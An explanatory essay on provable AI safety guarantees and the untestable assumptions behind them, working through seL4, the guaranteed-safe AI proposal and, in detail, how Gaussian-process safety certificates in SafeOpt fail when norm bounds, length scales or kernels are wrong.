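# When provable AI safety guarantees rest on assumptions nobody can check

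## What does a provable safety guarantee claim, and on what condition?

A provable safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that a system cannot cause a specified harm, or causes it with at most a stated probability, provided that certain assumptions about the world hold. Engineers already work with such statements in operating systems, aircraft controllers and robotics, and a number of AI researchers now want developers to supply them for powerful AI systems. Written out, a guarantee has the form

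*if A, then P(harm) ≤ δ.*

A is the complete list of assumptions. The failure allowance, δ (delta), is the probability with which the guarantee may fail even when every assumption in A is true. If δ = 0, the harm is impossible as long as those assumptions are true.

The proof shows that the bound follows from assumption A, but not that A is true. If A is false, the conditional claim is still true, but no conclusion about harm follows from it. The real probability of harm may be below δ or a thousand times above it, so a system can be dangerous even if the proof is correct.

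The operating-system kernel seL4 is an example. Its developers have a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code behaves as its specification requires. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind this proof, including that some 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. The developers' proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can flow, but they write, "We know this not to be the case." An attacker who times the machine's operations, for example, uses a channel outside the model. The proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

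Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, distinguish deductive statements, which follow from axioms, from inductive ones, which rest on observation. A proof about software is deductive and concerns a formal model, whereas "This computer is secure" is inductive. Their example is the row-hammer attack, in which an intruder changes one memory cell by repeatedly accessing its neighbours. The attack breaks the model's assumption that only a write to a cell can change that cell, but it does not refute any theorem about a verified system. Readers outside the field easily miss this distinction. In February 2018, a Google search by Murray and van Oorschot returned over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free".

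Such a guarantee is still worth having. Because of the seL4 proof, a security auditor no longer has to worry about 7,500 lines of C code, and what remains is short enough to read. Testing is conditional too. A company that tests its software on masses of generated inputs assumes that the software in use will never reach a state the tests missed, which is almost certainly false for any sizeable program. A proof has the advantage that its conditions are written down, but this advantage shrinks when some of them are not. In one verified processor model of about 7,000 lines, Murray and van Oorschot found that the isolation proof holds only against an attacker who cannot measure time, a condition that a reader has to infer from what the model omits.

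### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with guarantees of this kind. Its definition has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that shows, by a proof or a probability bound, that the system meets the specification.

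One proposed application is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The world model describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease. The specification requires the system to refuse any sequence that could be used to make a pathogen or a toxic chemical. The verifier checks that each sequence's risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

The definition requires a guarantee "with respect to the world model", and the formal version in the paper's appendix contains four objects: a policy, which is the rule by which the system picks its actions; a world model, which gives for each state and action a set of probability distributions over what happens next; a specification, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model; and a verifier, which computes or estimates that number. (The model may return a set of distributions to represent Knightian uncertainty, meaning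 uncertainty to which nobody can assign a single probability.) The system qualifies if the number falls in a permitted range. A separate criterion connects the world model to the real world, which is not one of the four objects. Under this criterion, the model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of covering too much.

In the notation above, that criterion belongs to A. Suppose the DNA model wrongly rates a dangerous sequence as harmless. The verifier then passes the sequence without error, and somebody synthesises a pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law alone, so better physics would not remove the problem. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), which presents a scheme for holding AI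 agents to agreed limits, credits a 1985 paper by Smith with the general point that a proof relates a system to a model, "never the model to the world".

The proposal's defenders reply that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is correct, and seL4's list has the same advantage. How much it helps depends on what people can do with a stated assumption, which varies greatly between assumptions.

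### Three grades of assumption

Some assumptions can be secured in advance, by physics or by how something is built. In a medical trial, for example, nobody observes how the treated patients would have fared without treatment. The analyst has to assume that these outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing has nothing to do with what it would have been. The economist Charles Manski points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) that randomised assignment makes this true by design, as long as all patients take the treatment assigned to them and none drop out. The analyst can then rely on the random assignment and does not have to infer the assumption from the results. People can still be mistaken about what is secured in this way, as they were when row-hammer broke an assumption that looked like plain physics.

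A second grade consists of refutable assumptions, which data can show to be false but never to be true. For example, an engineer might assume that a function's Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the function can change per unit of distance between inputs, is at most 3. If two exact measurements taken one unit apart differ by 5, the assumption is false. A thousand measurements consistent with the assumption would not prove it, because the function may spike between two of the measured points. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes the same asymmetry in computer security, where an observation can show that a system is insecure but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure.

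The remaining grade is the untestable assumption, on which no data obtainable before deployment has any bearing. The missing outcomes again provide the example, this time without a coin toss. Imagine that a company logs 90% of a system's runs and finds harm in 1% of the logged ones. The overall rate of harm is then

*0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × q,*

where q is the rate among the runs that nobody logged. The records contain nothing about q, which may be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate lies somewhere between 0.9% and 10.9%. To assume that the runs are missing at random is to set q at 1%, and the interval collapses to exactly 1%. Collecting more runs in the same way makes the 1% more precise and leaves q where it was. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, accordingly classes the assumption as non-refutable. He also states what he calls the Law of Decreasing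 Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference.

Before launch, nobody has observed any outcomes of deployment, so without an assumption that links tests to use, the rate of harm in deployment could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. The car probably fails less than once in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and no test before launch includes those drivers. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that shifts of this sort will occur.

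An assumption's grade depends on the circumstances as well as the wording. The design of an ideal trial ensures that data are "missing at random," but the same assumption can't be tested in passively collected records. Anyone grading the assumptions behind a guarantee therefore has to ask where each one comes from.

### Degrees of belief and fixed truths

Many safety guarantees draw on Bayesian statistics, the branch of statistics that treats probability as a degree of belief and revises it as data come in. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, introduce it with a committee whose members each hold a different theory of the world. The *prior* is the weight that each theory has before anyone looks at the data. The *likelihood* is the probability that a theory gave to the data that actually arrived. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so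 that the weights add up to one, yields the *posterior*:

*P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory).*

For example, suppose a valve fails once in 100 uses under one theory and once in 10 under another, and each theory has a prior of one half. The valve then works 20 times in a row. The probability of this is 0.99²⁰, about 0.82, under the first theory and 0.9²⁰, about 0.12, under the second. The posterior is therefore 87% for the first theory and 13% for the second, and the chance of failure on the next use, weighted by these posteriors, is 2.2%.

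*Misspecification* means that the true data-generating process lies outside the set of models under consideration. Suppose that the valve really fails once in 100 uses while it is new and once in two uses when it is worn. Both theories treat the failure rate as constant, so neither is true. Tests on new valves will still fit the first theory very well, and its posterior will climb towards 100%. The posteriors must add up to 100% across the listed theories, so any probability one theory loses goes to another on the list, never to one that nobody thought of. A posterior near 100% shows that a theory is far more probable than the listed alternatives, but an engineer who relies on it will still underestimate the failure rate of a worn valve by a factor of fifty.

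The committee also gives a guarantee. If all its members are equally plausible and one of them is right, the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least as high as the true probability. Bengio and colleagues turn this idea into theorems for learning systems. The A of their guarantee is the condition that the true theory has a prior weight above zero.

The 2.2% for the valve is an average over theories, weighted by belief, and it need not be right for the valve on the bench. If that valve has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on each use, it will still pass 20 trials about 12% of the time, and the engineer will then believe in a failure rate less than a quarter of the real one. A *frequentist* guarantee is about the particular case. It treats the truth as fixed and unknown, and its probability refers only to the randomness in the data. If the engineer repeated the whole procedure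 many times on the same machine, with fresh measurement noise each time, the stated bounds would fail in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. Safety engineers generally want this kind of guarantee because they are responsible for one machine, not an average over imagined ones. But finitely many measurements cannot restrict a completely arbitrary truth, so a frequentist guarantee has to assume in advance that the truth belongs to some limited class.

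### Why Gaussian processes are the test case

The safety guarantee whose assumptions researchers have examined most closely comes from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Engineers use it to predict an unknown function, such as a robot's performance at each setting of its controller, and to state how uncertain the prediction is. SafeOpt, an algorithm published in 2015, uses a GP to search for good settings while, with probability at least 1 − δ, trying only those whose performance stays above a safety threshold. Researchers have applied SafeOpt and its variants to robots and to deep brain stimulation. GP prediction is Bayesian, but the safety guarantee is a frequentist claim about a fixed function, and the theorem that connects the two needs assumptions.

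These assumptions are unusually explicit. The user must supply, among other things, a kernel (which sets how smooth the function is assumed to be), a bound on the noise, and an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, which measures how complicated the function is relative to the kernel. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that in applications that allow no failures and no tuning phase, all such assumptions should be "reasonable and verifiable by users". The norm bound does not meet that standard. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, know of no way to derive one from what engineers typically know. They contrast it with a Lipschitz constant, which engineers can sometimes get from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation.

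With GPs, researchers can also watch the guarantee fail. In a simulation they write the true function themselves, so they know which conditions of the theorem hold and can measure what happens when one does not. Fiedler and colleagues used simulations to test a common shortcut. The theorem multiplies the GP's uncertainty by a calculated factor to get a safety margin, but programmers had often used a constant such as 2 instead. With that constant, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, even though the function and noise were of the kind that the theory allows. In their 2025 summary, Fiedler and colleagues report that a false norm bound also leads to significant safety violations. Nobody can run the corresponding experiment on a DNA-screening system, because nobody can write down the true relation between molecules and disease and compare the world model with it.

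In both SafeOpt and guaranteed-safe AI, a theorem turns something the user supplies into a certificate, so the certificate is only as reliable as that input. For SafeOpt the input is mainly the norm bound, and for guaranteed-safe AI it is the world model. This argument carries over to AI in general, but the 29% failure rate does not. That rate comes from one artificial function on a short interval, with a safety threshold that the experimenters chose, and it is not the probability that a guaranteed-safe AI system does harm. The argument would be much weaker if AI developers could secure by construction what GP users have to guess, so the comparison has to consider each assumption separately.

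## How does a Gaussian process turn measurements into a safety certificate?

An engineer uses SafeOpt to find the setting x that maximizes a machine's performance f(x), without trying any setting where f(x) is below a threshold h. The engineer doesn't know f and can learn about it only by running the machine at some x and taking a noisy reading, y = f(x) + ε. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tune the controller of a four-rotor drone. Trials take time and wear the machine, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, so the engineer also wants to run few of them.

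In a simple example, a drone has a single dial that moves in steps of 0.1 and is now set to 0. The performance score must not fall below h = 0.5.

The certificate applies to f(x), the average score over the noise, not the score of any single run. This difference does not matter if the readings vary because a sensor is imprecise. But if they vary because gusts of wind change how well the drone flies, a setting can satisfy f(x) ≥ h and the drone can still crash in a strong gust.

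### Kernel, prediction and norm

The kernel connects a reading at one setting with the values at others. It is a function k(x, x′) that states how strongly the values of f at x and x′ are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

*k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2l²),*

where l, the length scale, sets the distance over which values stay related. With l = 1, k is 0.98 for two settings 0.2 apart and 0.01 for two settings 3 apart. A reading at 0 is then highly informative about the setting 0.2 and almost useless for the setting 3.

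A Gaussian process treats the values of f at any finite collection of settings as jointly normal, with mean zero before any data arrive and with covariances taken from the kernel. Suppose the engineer has tried t settings. Write **y** for the list of readings, K for the t × t table of kernel values between the tried settings, **c**(x) for the list of kernel values between x and each tried setting, and I for the identity matrix. The prediction at x and its variance are then

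*μ(x) = **c**(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ **y***

*σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **c**(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ **c**(x).*

The number λ is the noise variance that the user enters. The prediction μ(x) is a weighted sum of the readings, in which readings from related settings count most. The variance σ²(x) starts at k(x, x), which is 1 for the squared exponential kernel, and shrinks near settings that the engineer has tried. It does not depend on the values of the readings, so a surprising reading does not increase σ(x).

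The safety theorem also needs the RKHS norm of f. Every kernel has its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel, each centred on a different setting, together with the limits of such sums. If f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), then its RKHS norm ‖f‖ is given by

*‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).*

The norm is large when f differs sharply between settings that are similar under the kernel. With l = 1, a function that equals 1 at both 0 and 0.2 can have a norm as small as 1.0, but one that equals 1 at 0 and −1 at 0.2 has a norm of at least 10. With l = 0.2, the values 1 and −1 at those points would require a norm of only 2.3, so a norm can be interpreted only if the kernel is known.

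### The confidence bound

The standard deviation σ(x) is not yet a safety margin. It describes a degree of belief about one setting at one moment, and the engineer needs a frequentist bound that holds at every setting and after every trial:

*|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) for all x and at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ.*

The multiplier β does the work of the theorem. In a form that a computer can evaluate, it is

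*β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).*

B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of f, and the user has to know it before the first trial. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) note in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* that a user without a bound can guess one and keep doubling it. In ordinary optimisation, a guess that is too low only reduces performance along the way, but if the user relies on the bound to decide which settings are safe to try, the same guess can crash the drone.

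R is the scale of the noise. The theorem requires the noise to be sub-Gaussian, which means that for every number ν, and whatever happened in earlier trials,

*E[exp(νε)] ≤ exp(ν²R²/2).*

In words, the errors average zero, and large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation R, or rarer. The noise need not be normally distributed. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) mentions noise confined to the range from −R to R as an example that qualifies. The user has to know R or an upper bound on it.

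The other symbols require no knowledge of the machine. The user chooses δ and fixes any positive λ in advance, though the choice of λ affects the margin's width. The log-determinant, ln det(I + K/λ), is computed from the kernel and the list of tried settings, and it grows with the number and variety of trials.

The proof splits the prediction error into two parts. The first arises because the formula for μ pulls predictions towards zero, which distorts the prediction at x by at most B·σ(x). The second comes from noise in the readings. The noise bound must hold at all times at once, rather than at one preselected moment, because the engineer uses the results of each trial to choose the next setting. To get such a bound, the proof turns the accumulated effect of the noise into a quantity that behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays only games that are fair or worse.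 By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a fortune ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

In the drone example, let B = 2, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, and suppose the first flight at setting 0 scores 1.515. Then μ(0) = 1.515/1.01 = 1.50 and σ(0) = √(0.01/1.01) = 0.0995. The determinant is 1 + 1/0.01 = 101, so

*β = 2 + √(ln 101 + 2 ln 100) = 2 + √(4.62 + 9.21) = 5.72.*

The margin is 5.72 × 0.0995 = 0.57, and f(0) is at least 0.93.

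It took researchers some years to get the multiplier down to this size. Srinivas and colleagues proved the first bound of the kind, for noise with a hard limit. Their multiplier contains the maximum information gain γ, which is the most that a given number of measurements could reveal about f, and a numerical factor of 300 in front of it. In the drone example their β comes to more than 300, and the margin to more than 30 on a score of about 1.5. No setting would ever qualify as safe on such terms without an enormous number of flights. Chowdhury and Gopalan removed the large constant and admitted sub-Gaussian noise:

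*β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).*

Their theorem sets λ just above 1, however, and with that choice the margin after the first flight is still about 1.7.

The computable formula above follows from a theorem in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, which later work on the problem largely overlooked. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, rederive the theorem with a simpler proof and show how much depends on the freedom to choose λ. They still assume that the user knows B. They also report a result by Tor Lattimore that bounds of this type cannot, in general, depend more weakly on the information gain, which limits how much a better proof could narrow the margins. The wide margins of the early theorems may explain why programmers take the shortcut of setting β to 2, which in the example gives a margin of 0.20 where the theorem requires 0.57.

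The theorem does not assume that f was drawn from the Gaussian process. Srinivas and colleagues point out that, for the usual kernels and a continuous range of settings, a function drawn from the process has an infinite RKHS norm with probability 1, because such draws are rougher than the functions in the RKHS. An engineer who took the process as a literal statement of belief about f would therefore be certain that f violates the condition ‖f‖ ≤ B. Chowdhury and Gopalan accordingly call their Gaussian prior and noise model "only an aid to algorithm design". The safety claim rests on B and R, and the prior cannot make up for an error in either.

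### SafeOpt, step by step

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that builds on the bound of Srinivas and colleagues but works with any valid β. It also uses a Lipschitz constant L for f. One round goes as follows.

1. Begin with a set S of settings that count as safe. In the first round this is a starting set that the user supplies.
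2. For each setting, compute the interval from μ(x) − β·σ(x) to μ(x) + β·σ(x), and intersect it with the intervals from earlier rounds. Call the lower end ℓ(x) and the upper end u(x).
3. Add a setting x′ to S if some x already in S satisfies ℓ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h. Even if f falls as fast as L allows on the way from x to x′, it is then still above the threshold on arrival.
4. Within S, mark the settings that might be the best, meaning those whose u(x) is at least as high as the highest ℓ in the set. Also mark those that might enlarge S, meaning those from which u(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h for some x′ outside.
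5. Try the marked setting with the widest interval, record the reading and start again.

The drone's starting set contains only the setting 0. Let L = 2. After the first flight, ℓ(0) = 0.93, so performance at a setting 0.2 away is at least 0.93 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.53, and that setting qualifies. Performance at a setting 0.3 away could be as low as 0.33, so that setting does not qualify. The safe set grows from one setting to five, spanning −0.2 to 0.2.

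At 0.2 the Gaussian process predicts 1.47 with a margin of 1.26, so its interval reaches down to 0.21. That is too low for the confidence bound alone to admit the setting, which is admitted only because of the Lipschitz constant L. Sui and colleagues also describe a version without L, which accepts a setting only when that setting's own interval lies above h. In the example, that version would stop at 0.1 after the first flight.

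The intervals at −0.2 and 0.2 are the widest in the safe set, so SafeOpt picks one of them. Suppose it picks 0.2 and the flight scores 1.6. With two readings, β rises slightly to 5.95, but σ(0.2) drops from 0.22 to 0.09, and ℓ(0.2) becomes 1.04. The setting 0.4 is now safe as well, because 1.04 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.64, but 0.5 is not, because 1.04 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.44. The lower limit stays at −0.2, where the engineer has learned little.

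Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and SafeOpt finds, after a finite number of trials, a setting close to the best one it could reach safely. SafeOpt never finds the best setting overall if unsafe settings separate it from the starting point. In a test on film ratings, SafeOpt started from *Return of the Jedi* and went on to suggest *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the safety threshold. An algorithm with no safety rule suggested *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold, within its first four suggestions.

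The constant L = 2 in the example comes from the norm bound B. Chowdhury and Gopalan use the fact that a norm bound and a smooth kernel together imply a Lipschitz constant, which for the squared exponential kernel is B/l, here 2/1. An engineer who knows B can therefore calculate L, but a Lipschitz constant does not guarantee a norm bound. The function |x| never changes faster than 1 per unit, but it has a kink at 0, and on a continuous range the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel contains no function with a kink. The norm bound is therefore the more demanding assumption. The safety guarantee of LoSBO, a later algorithm by Fiedler and colleagues, relies on L and a noise limit, not on B.

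### The assumptions and their grades

The 99% in the drone example depends on every one of the following conditions.

- *The settings in the starting set are safe.* This is refutable. Engineers typically obtain a first controller from a model of the machine, in which case the certificate inherits any mistake in that model. A drone that has flown at setting 0 for months provides better evidence, since repeated runs narrow down f(0) as far as anyone likes, provided that the noise assumption holds.

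- *The noise is sub-Gaussian, and its scale is at most R.* This is refutable for the most part. Repeated readings at one setting can reveal a scatter larger than R, but they cannot exclude a rare and enormous error. A constant offset in the sensor is harder to find, because it shifts all readings equally and only a second instrument can expose it. Where the errors average zero and physics confines them to a known range, the engineer can secure the assumption in advance.

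- *f changes by at most L per unit of distance.* This too is refutable, unless physics secures it. In their simulated test Sui and colleagues estimated L from the slopes of random functions drawn from the Gaussian process. On a real machine such an estimate is only as good as the kernel. Estimating L from the machine itself requires trials, and Fiedler and colleagues object that those trials would already have to be safe.

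- *f is the same function throughout.* The theorem treats f as fixed, so this condition is part of the set-up and easy to overlook. An engineer can repeat an old trial to check for drift during tuning. Whether f stays the same once the drone is in service, after its motors have worn, is untestable before then.

- *f lies in the RKHS of the chosen kernel.* The grade depends on the dial. If it has finitely many positions, the assumption is secured by construction, because with a kernel such as the squared exponential every function on a finite set belongs to the space, as Sui and colleagues note. If the dial turns continuously, the assumption is untestable on its own. Some function in the space passes through any finite list of values, so no record of trials can contradict it.

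- *The RKHS norm of f is at most B.* This is refutable. If the exact values were 1.5 at setting 0 and 1.0 at setting 0.2, the norm would have to be at least 2.8, and B = 2 would be false. But values at finitely many settings only ever yield a lower limit on the norm, and the certificate needs an upper one. A dial with finitely many positions does not help here, since it guarantees that the norm is finite and leaves open how large it is. The norm also depends on the whole of f, including the settings that SafeOpt has not yet admitted, and a steep drop just beyond the last safe setting may leave no trace in the readings.

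## What happens when the kernel, smoothness bound or noise model is wrong?

In the drone example, the engineer entered a norm bound of B = 2, and after one flight SafeOpt classified every setting from −0.2 to 0.2 as safe. Suppose the true score is 1.5 at setting 0 and 0.4 at setting 0.2. Any function with these values has a norm of at least 5.6, so the bound is false. Setting 0.2 is unsafe because its score is below the threshold of 0.5. The engineer cannot learn this from the first flight, which measures only the score at 0. SafeOpt next tries −0.2 or 0.2, so the drone may crash on its second flight.

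The error in B affects both the multiplier β and the Lipschitz constant, which the engineer calculated from B. With B = 5.6, β would have been 9.3 instead of 5.7, and the lower limit at setting 0 would have been 0.57 instead of 0.93. The Lipschitz constant would have been 5.6 instead of 2. With both corrections, SafeOpt would have admitted no new setting.

### A norm bound that is too low

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often a false norm bound leads to unsafe trials. They built a function with a norm of exactly 10 from a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.14. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average, so some settings were unsafe, and supplied a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope they found. Then they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with δ = 0.01, using random safe starts and fresh noise. When they gave SafeOpt the true norm, no run tried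 an unsafe setting. With an assumed norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs did, compared with the roughly 100 the guarantee permits. Setting β = 2, a common shortcut, produced the 2,862 unsafe runs mentioned earlier.

The Lipschitz constant L was correct throughout, so only the confidence intervals caused these failures. An engineer who calculated L from the false norm would have got both L and the intervals wrong.

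This function was the worst of 100 that Fiedler and colleagues tested, all with norm 10 and with 10,000 runs each:

| What the user entered | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average of 100 functions | Unsafe runs, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| Norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% |
| Norm 10 (true) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% |
| Norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% |

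For a norm of 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs is below the permitted 1%. But the guarantee is frequentist and applies to each function separately, and one function accounts for about a sixth of the unsafe runs. An engineer with a single machine does not know whether it resembles the average function or the worst one, so safe runs on other machines are weak evidence that a norm bound is high enough for this one.

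Entering a very large norm to be safe is not very practical either. Almost a third of the runs never got beyond their starting point even with the true norm, and this rose to more than two thirds with twice the true norm.

Whether a false interval leads to an unsafe trial depends on which points SafeOpt tries. In a separate test, Fiedler and colleagues checked the intervals without running SafeOpt. They generated 100 functions of norm 10 on the range from −2 to 2 and, for each function, 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings. They counted a violation whenever the function left the band μ ± 2σ anywhere on the range. On average, 2,727 of a function's 10,000 data sets led to a violation, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

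The standard deviation of the violation counts is larger than their average because the band nearly always holds for most functions and nearly always fails for roughly a quarter of them. If every function had the same 27% chance of a violation, the counts would typically differ from the average by only about 45. If the band failed in every data set for some functions and in none for the rest, the standard deviation would be about 4,450, which is close to the measured figure.

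A likely reason is that all the readings came from settings between 0 and 1. Far from any reading, the Gaussian process predicts 0 with σ = 1, so the band there runs from −2 to 2 whatever the readings are. A function of norm 10 can reach 10, and if it exceeds 2 in that region, it leaves the band every time. Taking more readings between 0 and 1 would not help. The 27% therefore depends on the mix of functions in the test and is not the risk for any one machine.

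*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates B from the data instead of having the user supply it. The proof assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of computer-generated random functions come from the same distribution. In the paper's version of SafeOpt, B also replaces the Lipschitz constant, so an error in B affects both the intervals and the steps between settings.

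### The right kernel family with the wrong length scale

The engineer also has to choose the kernel's length scale. If the length scale is wrong, the true function may not be in the function space, even if the kernel family is right.

For kernels that depend only on the distance between two settings, a function's squared norm can be computed by splitting the function into waves of different frequencies. Each wave adds its squared strength divided by the weight the kernel gives to its frequency. For the squared exponential kernel, the weight at frequency ω is proportional to exp(−l²ω²/2), where l is the length scale. A longer length scale gives fast waves much less weight, so they add much more to the norm.

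Take the bump f(x) = exp(−x²/2), which is a single copy of the kernel with length scale 1. Its norm under a kernel with length scale l is given by

*‖f‖² = 1 / (l·√(2 − l²)), for l below √2.*

At l = 1 the norm is 1, and at l = 1.4 it is 1.9. At l = √2 (about 1.414) and above, the sum over frequencies is infinite. If an engineer enters a length scale of 1.5, the space excludes the bump, and no value of B makes the theorem apply. Too short a length scale does less damage. At l = 0.2 the norm is again 1.9, so a moderate increase in B covers the function, although SafeOpt then learns less from each trial. If the dial has finitely many positions, the norm is finite but may be very large.

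A wrong length scale does less harm with the Matérn kernels, a family suited to rougher functions. It changes the norms but not which functions the space contains. With the Matérn-3/2 kernel on a single dial, a length scale four times too long can multiply the norm by up to 8. Fiedler and colleagues tested an error of this size on functions from a Matérn kernel. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, but in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, since the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average. Whichever is correct, at least one function had unsafe trials in more than nine times the permitted 1% of runs.

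Another of their tests used the right length scale but the wrong kernel family, applying a squared exponential kernel to functions from the Matérn-3/2 space. Those functions are generally too rough for the squared exponential kernel, so the theorem no longer applied, but the results hardly changed. A false assumption removes the proof of safety, but whether it also makes the search dangerous depends on the kind of error. In these tests, the length scale mattered more than the kernel family.

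### Length scales fitted to data

Engineers rarely know the length scale in advance, so they usually choose the value that makes the readings most probable, a method called maximum marginal likelihood.

*Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* (Hadji and Szábo, 2019) studies credible sets, which are regions that contain a stated share of the posterior probability, such as 95%. Its theorem covers priors with a close relative of the squared exponential kernel, when the true function is "self-similar", meaning that its component waves shrink as a fixed power of their frequency. For every such function, the probability that the credible set contains it tends to zero as the data accumulate. Widening the set does not prevent this if the widening factor grows more slowly than the square root of log n, where n measures the amount of data.

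Their proof uses an idealised model in which the whole function is visible through continuous noise, but they found the same problem in ordinary regression with the squared exponential kernel. A 95% interval at a single setting is μ ± 1.96σ, so their simulation effectively tests the shortcut β = 2 with a fitted length scale. At the function's highest point, the interval contained the true value in 1 of 100 repetitions with 100 readings, 1 with 500, and none with 1,000. At a second setting, the share of intervals containing the true value fell from 84% to 57% as the number of readings rose from 100 to 1,000. At a third, it never fell below 92%.

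The fitted length scale is too long, so the prediction is too smooth and underestimates the peak. As the number of readings grows from 100 to 1,000, the average width of the interval shrinks from 0.40 to 0.18, which is too narrow to cover the remaining error. An overly smooth prediction also overestimates sharp dips, and this is the dangerous error for SafeOpt because it makes a setting in a dip look better than it is.

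Hadji and Szábo also found an exception for analytic functions, which are extremely smooth, where widening the credible set by a constant factor makes it reliable. For a much larger class of functions, a factor proportional to log n is enough. In the simulation, widening by log n raised the success rate to at least 96% at all three settings, but made the intervals 4.6 to 6.9 times as wide. Some extra width is unavoidable because, as they explain, earlier work had proved that no method can give confidence sets that are both reliable and as small as possible across a wide range of smoothness.

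Even when an expert chooses a kernel carefully, many other kernels fit the same beliefs. *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice* (Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) tests whether using one of those would change a decision. The method gradually alters the original kernel until the decision changes. The user then compares random functions drawn from the two kernels, and the researchers also check whether the kernels differ by more than uncertainty about the fitted hyperparameters, such as the length scale, would explain. If the user has no reason to prefer either kernel, the decision rests on an arbitrary choice.

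Stephenson and colleagues tested a hospital alarm that goes off if a patient's heart rate may exceed 130 beats per minute an hour and a half later. With the original kernel, the 95th percentile of the prediction stayed below 130. Changing the kernel's weights on individual frequencies by at most 24% raised it above 130, and the two kernels still counted as interchangeable. For a second patient, whose heart rate was falling at the end of the record, the kernel that changed the decision was visibly different from the original, so they could not call that decision fragile. In a third test, on a thousand images of handwritten digits, for every image they found a kernel close to the original that changed the predicted digit.

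Stephenson and colleagues also compared two predictions from the same 24 artificial data points. A prediction in the middle of the data changed only under a kernel that looked clearly different from the original, whereas one beyond the last data point changed under a kernel whose random functions looked the same. SafeOpt makes the second kind of prediction whenever it enlarges its safe set, because it has to judge settings beyond those already tried. They stress that their method can show that a decision is fragile but can never certify that it is robust.

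In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) derive an error bound from a range of plausible length scales instead of a single value. They compute the posterior standard deviation σ with the shortest length scale in the range and enlarge its multiplier. They prove that this bound contains the bounds for every length scale in the range. If the range contains the true length scale with probability 1 − δ given the data, and the bound for a known length scale holds with probability 1 − ρ, their bound holds with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ).

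That probability is Bayesian, because Capone and colleagues assume that the length scale is drawn from a known distribution and the function is then drawn from a Gaussian process with that length scale. They see no direct equivalent for a fixed function with a bounded norm, the case SafeOpt's guarantee covers. Instead of a single length scale, the user must supply a probability distribution over length scales.

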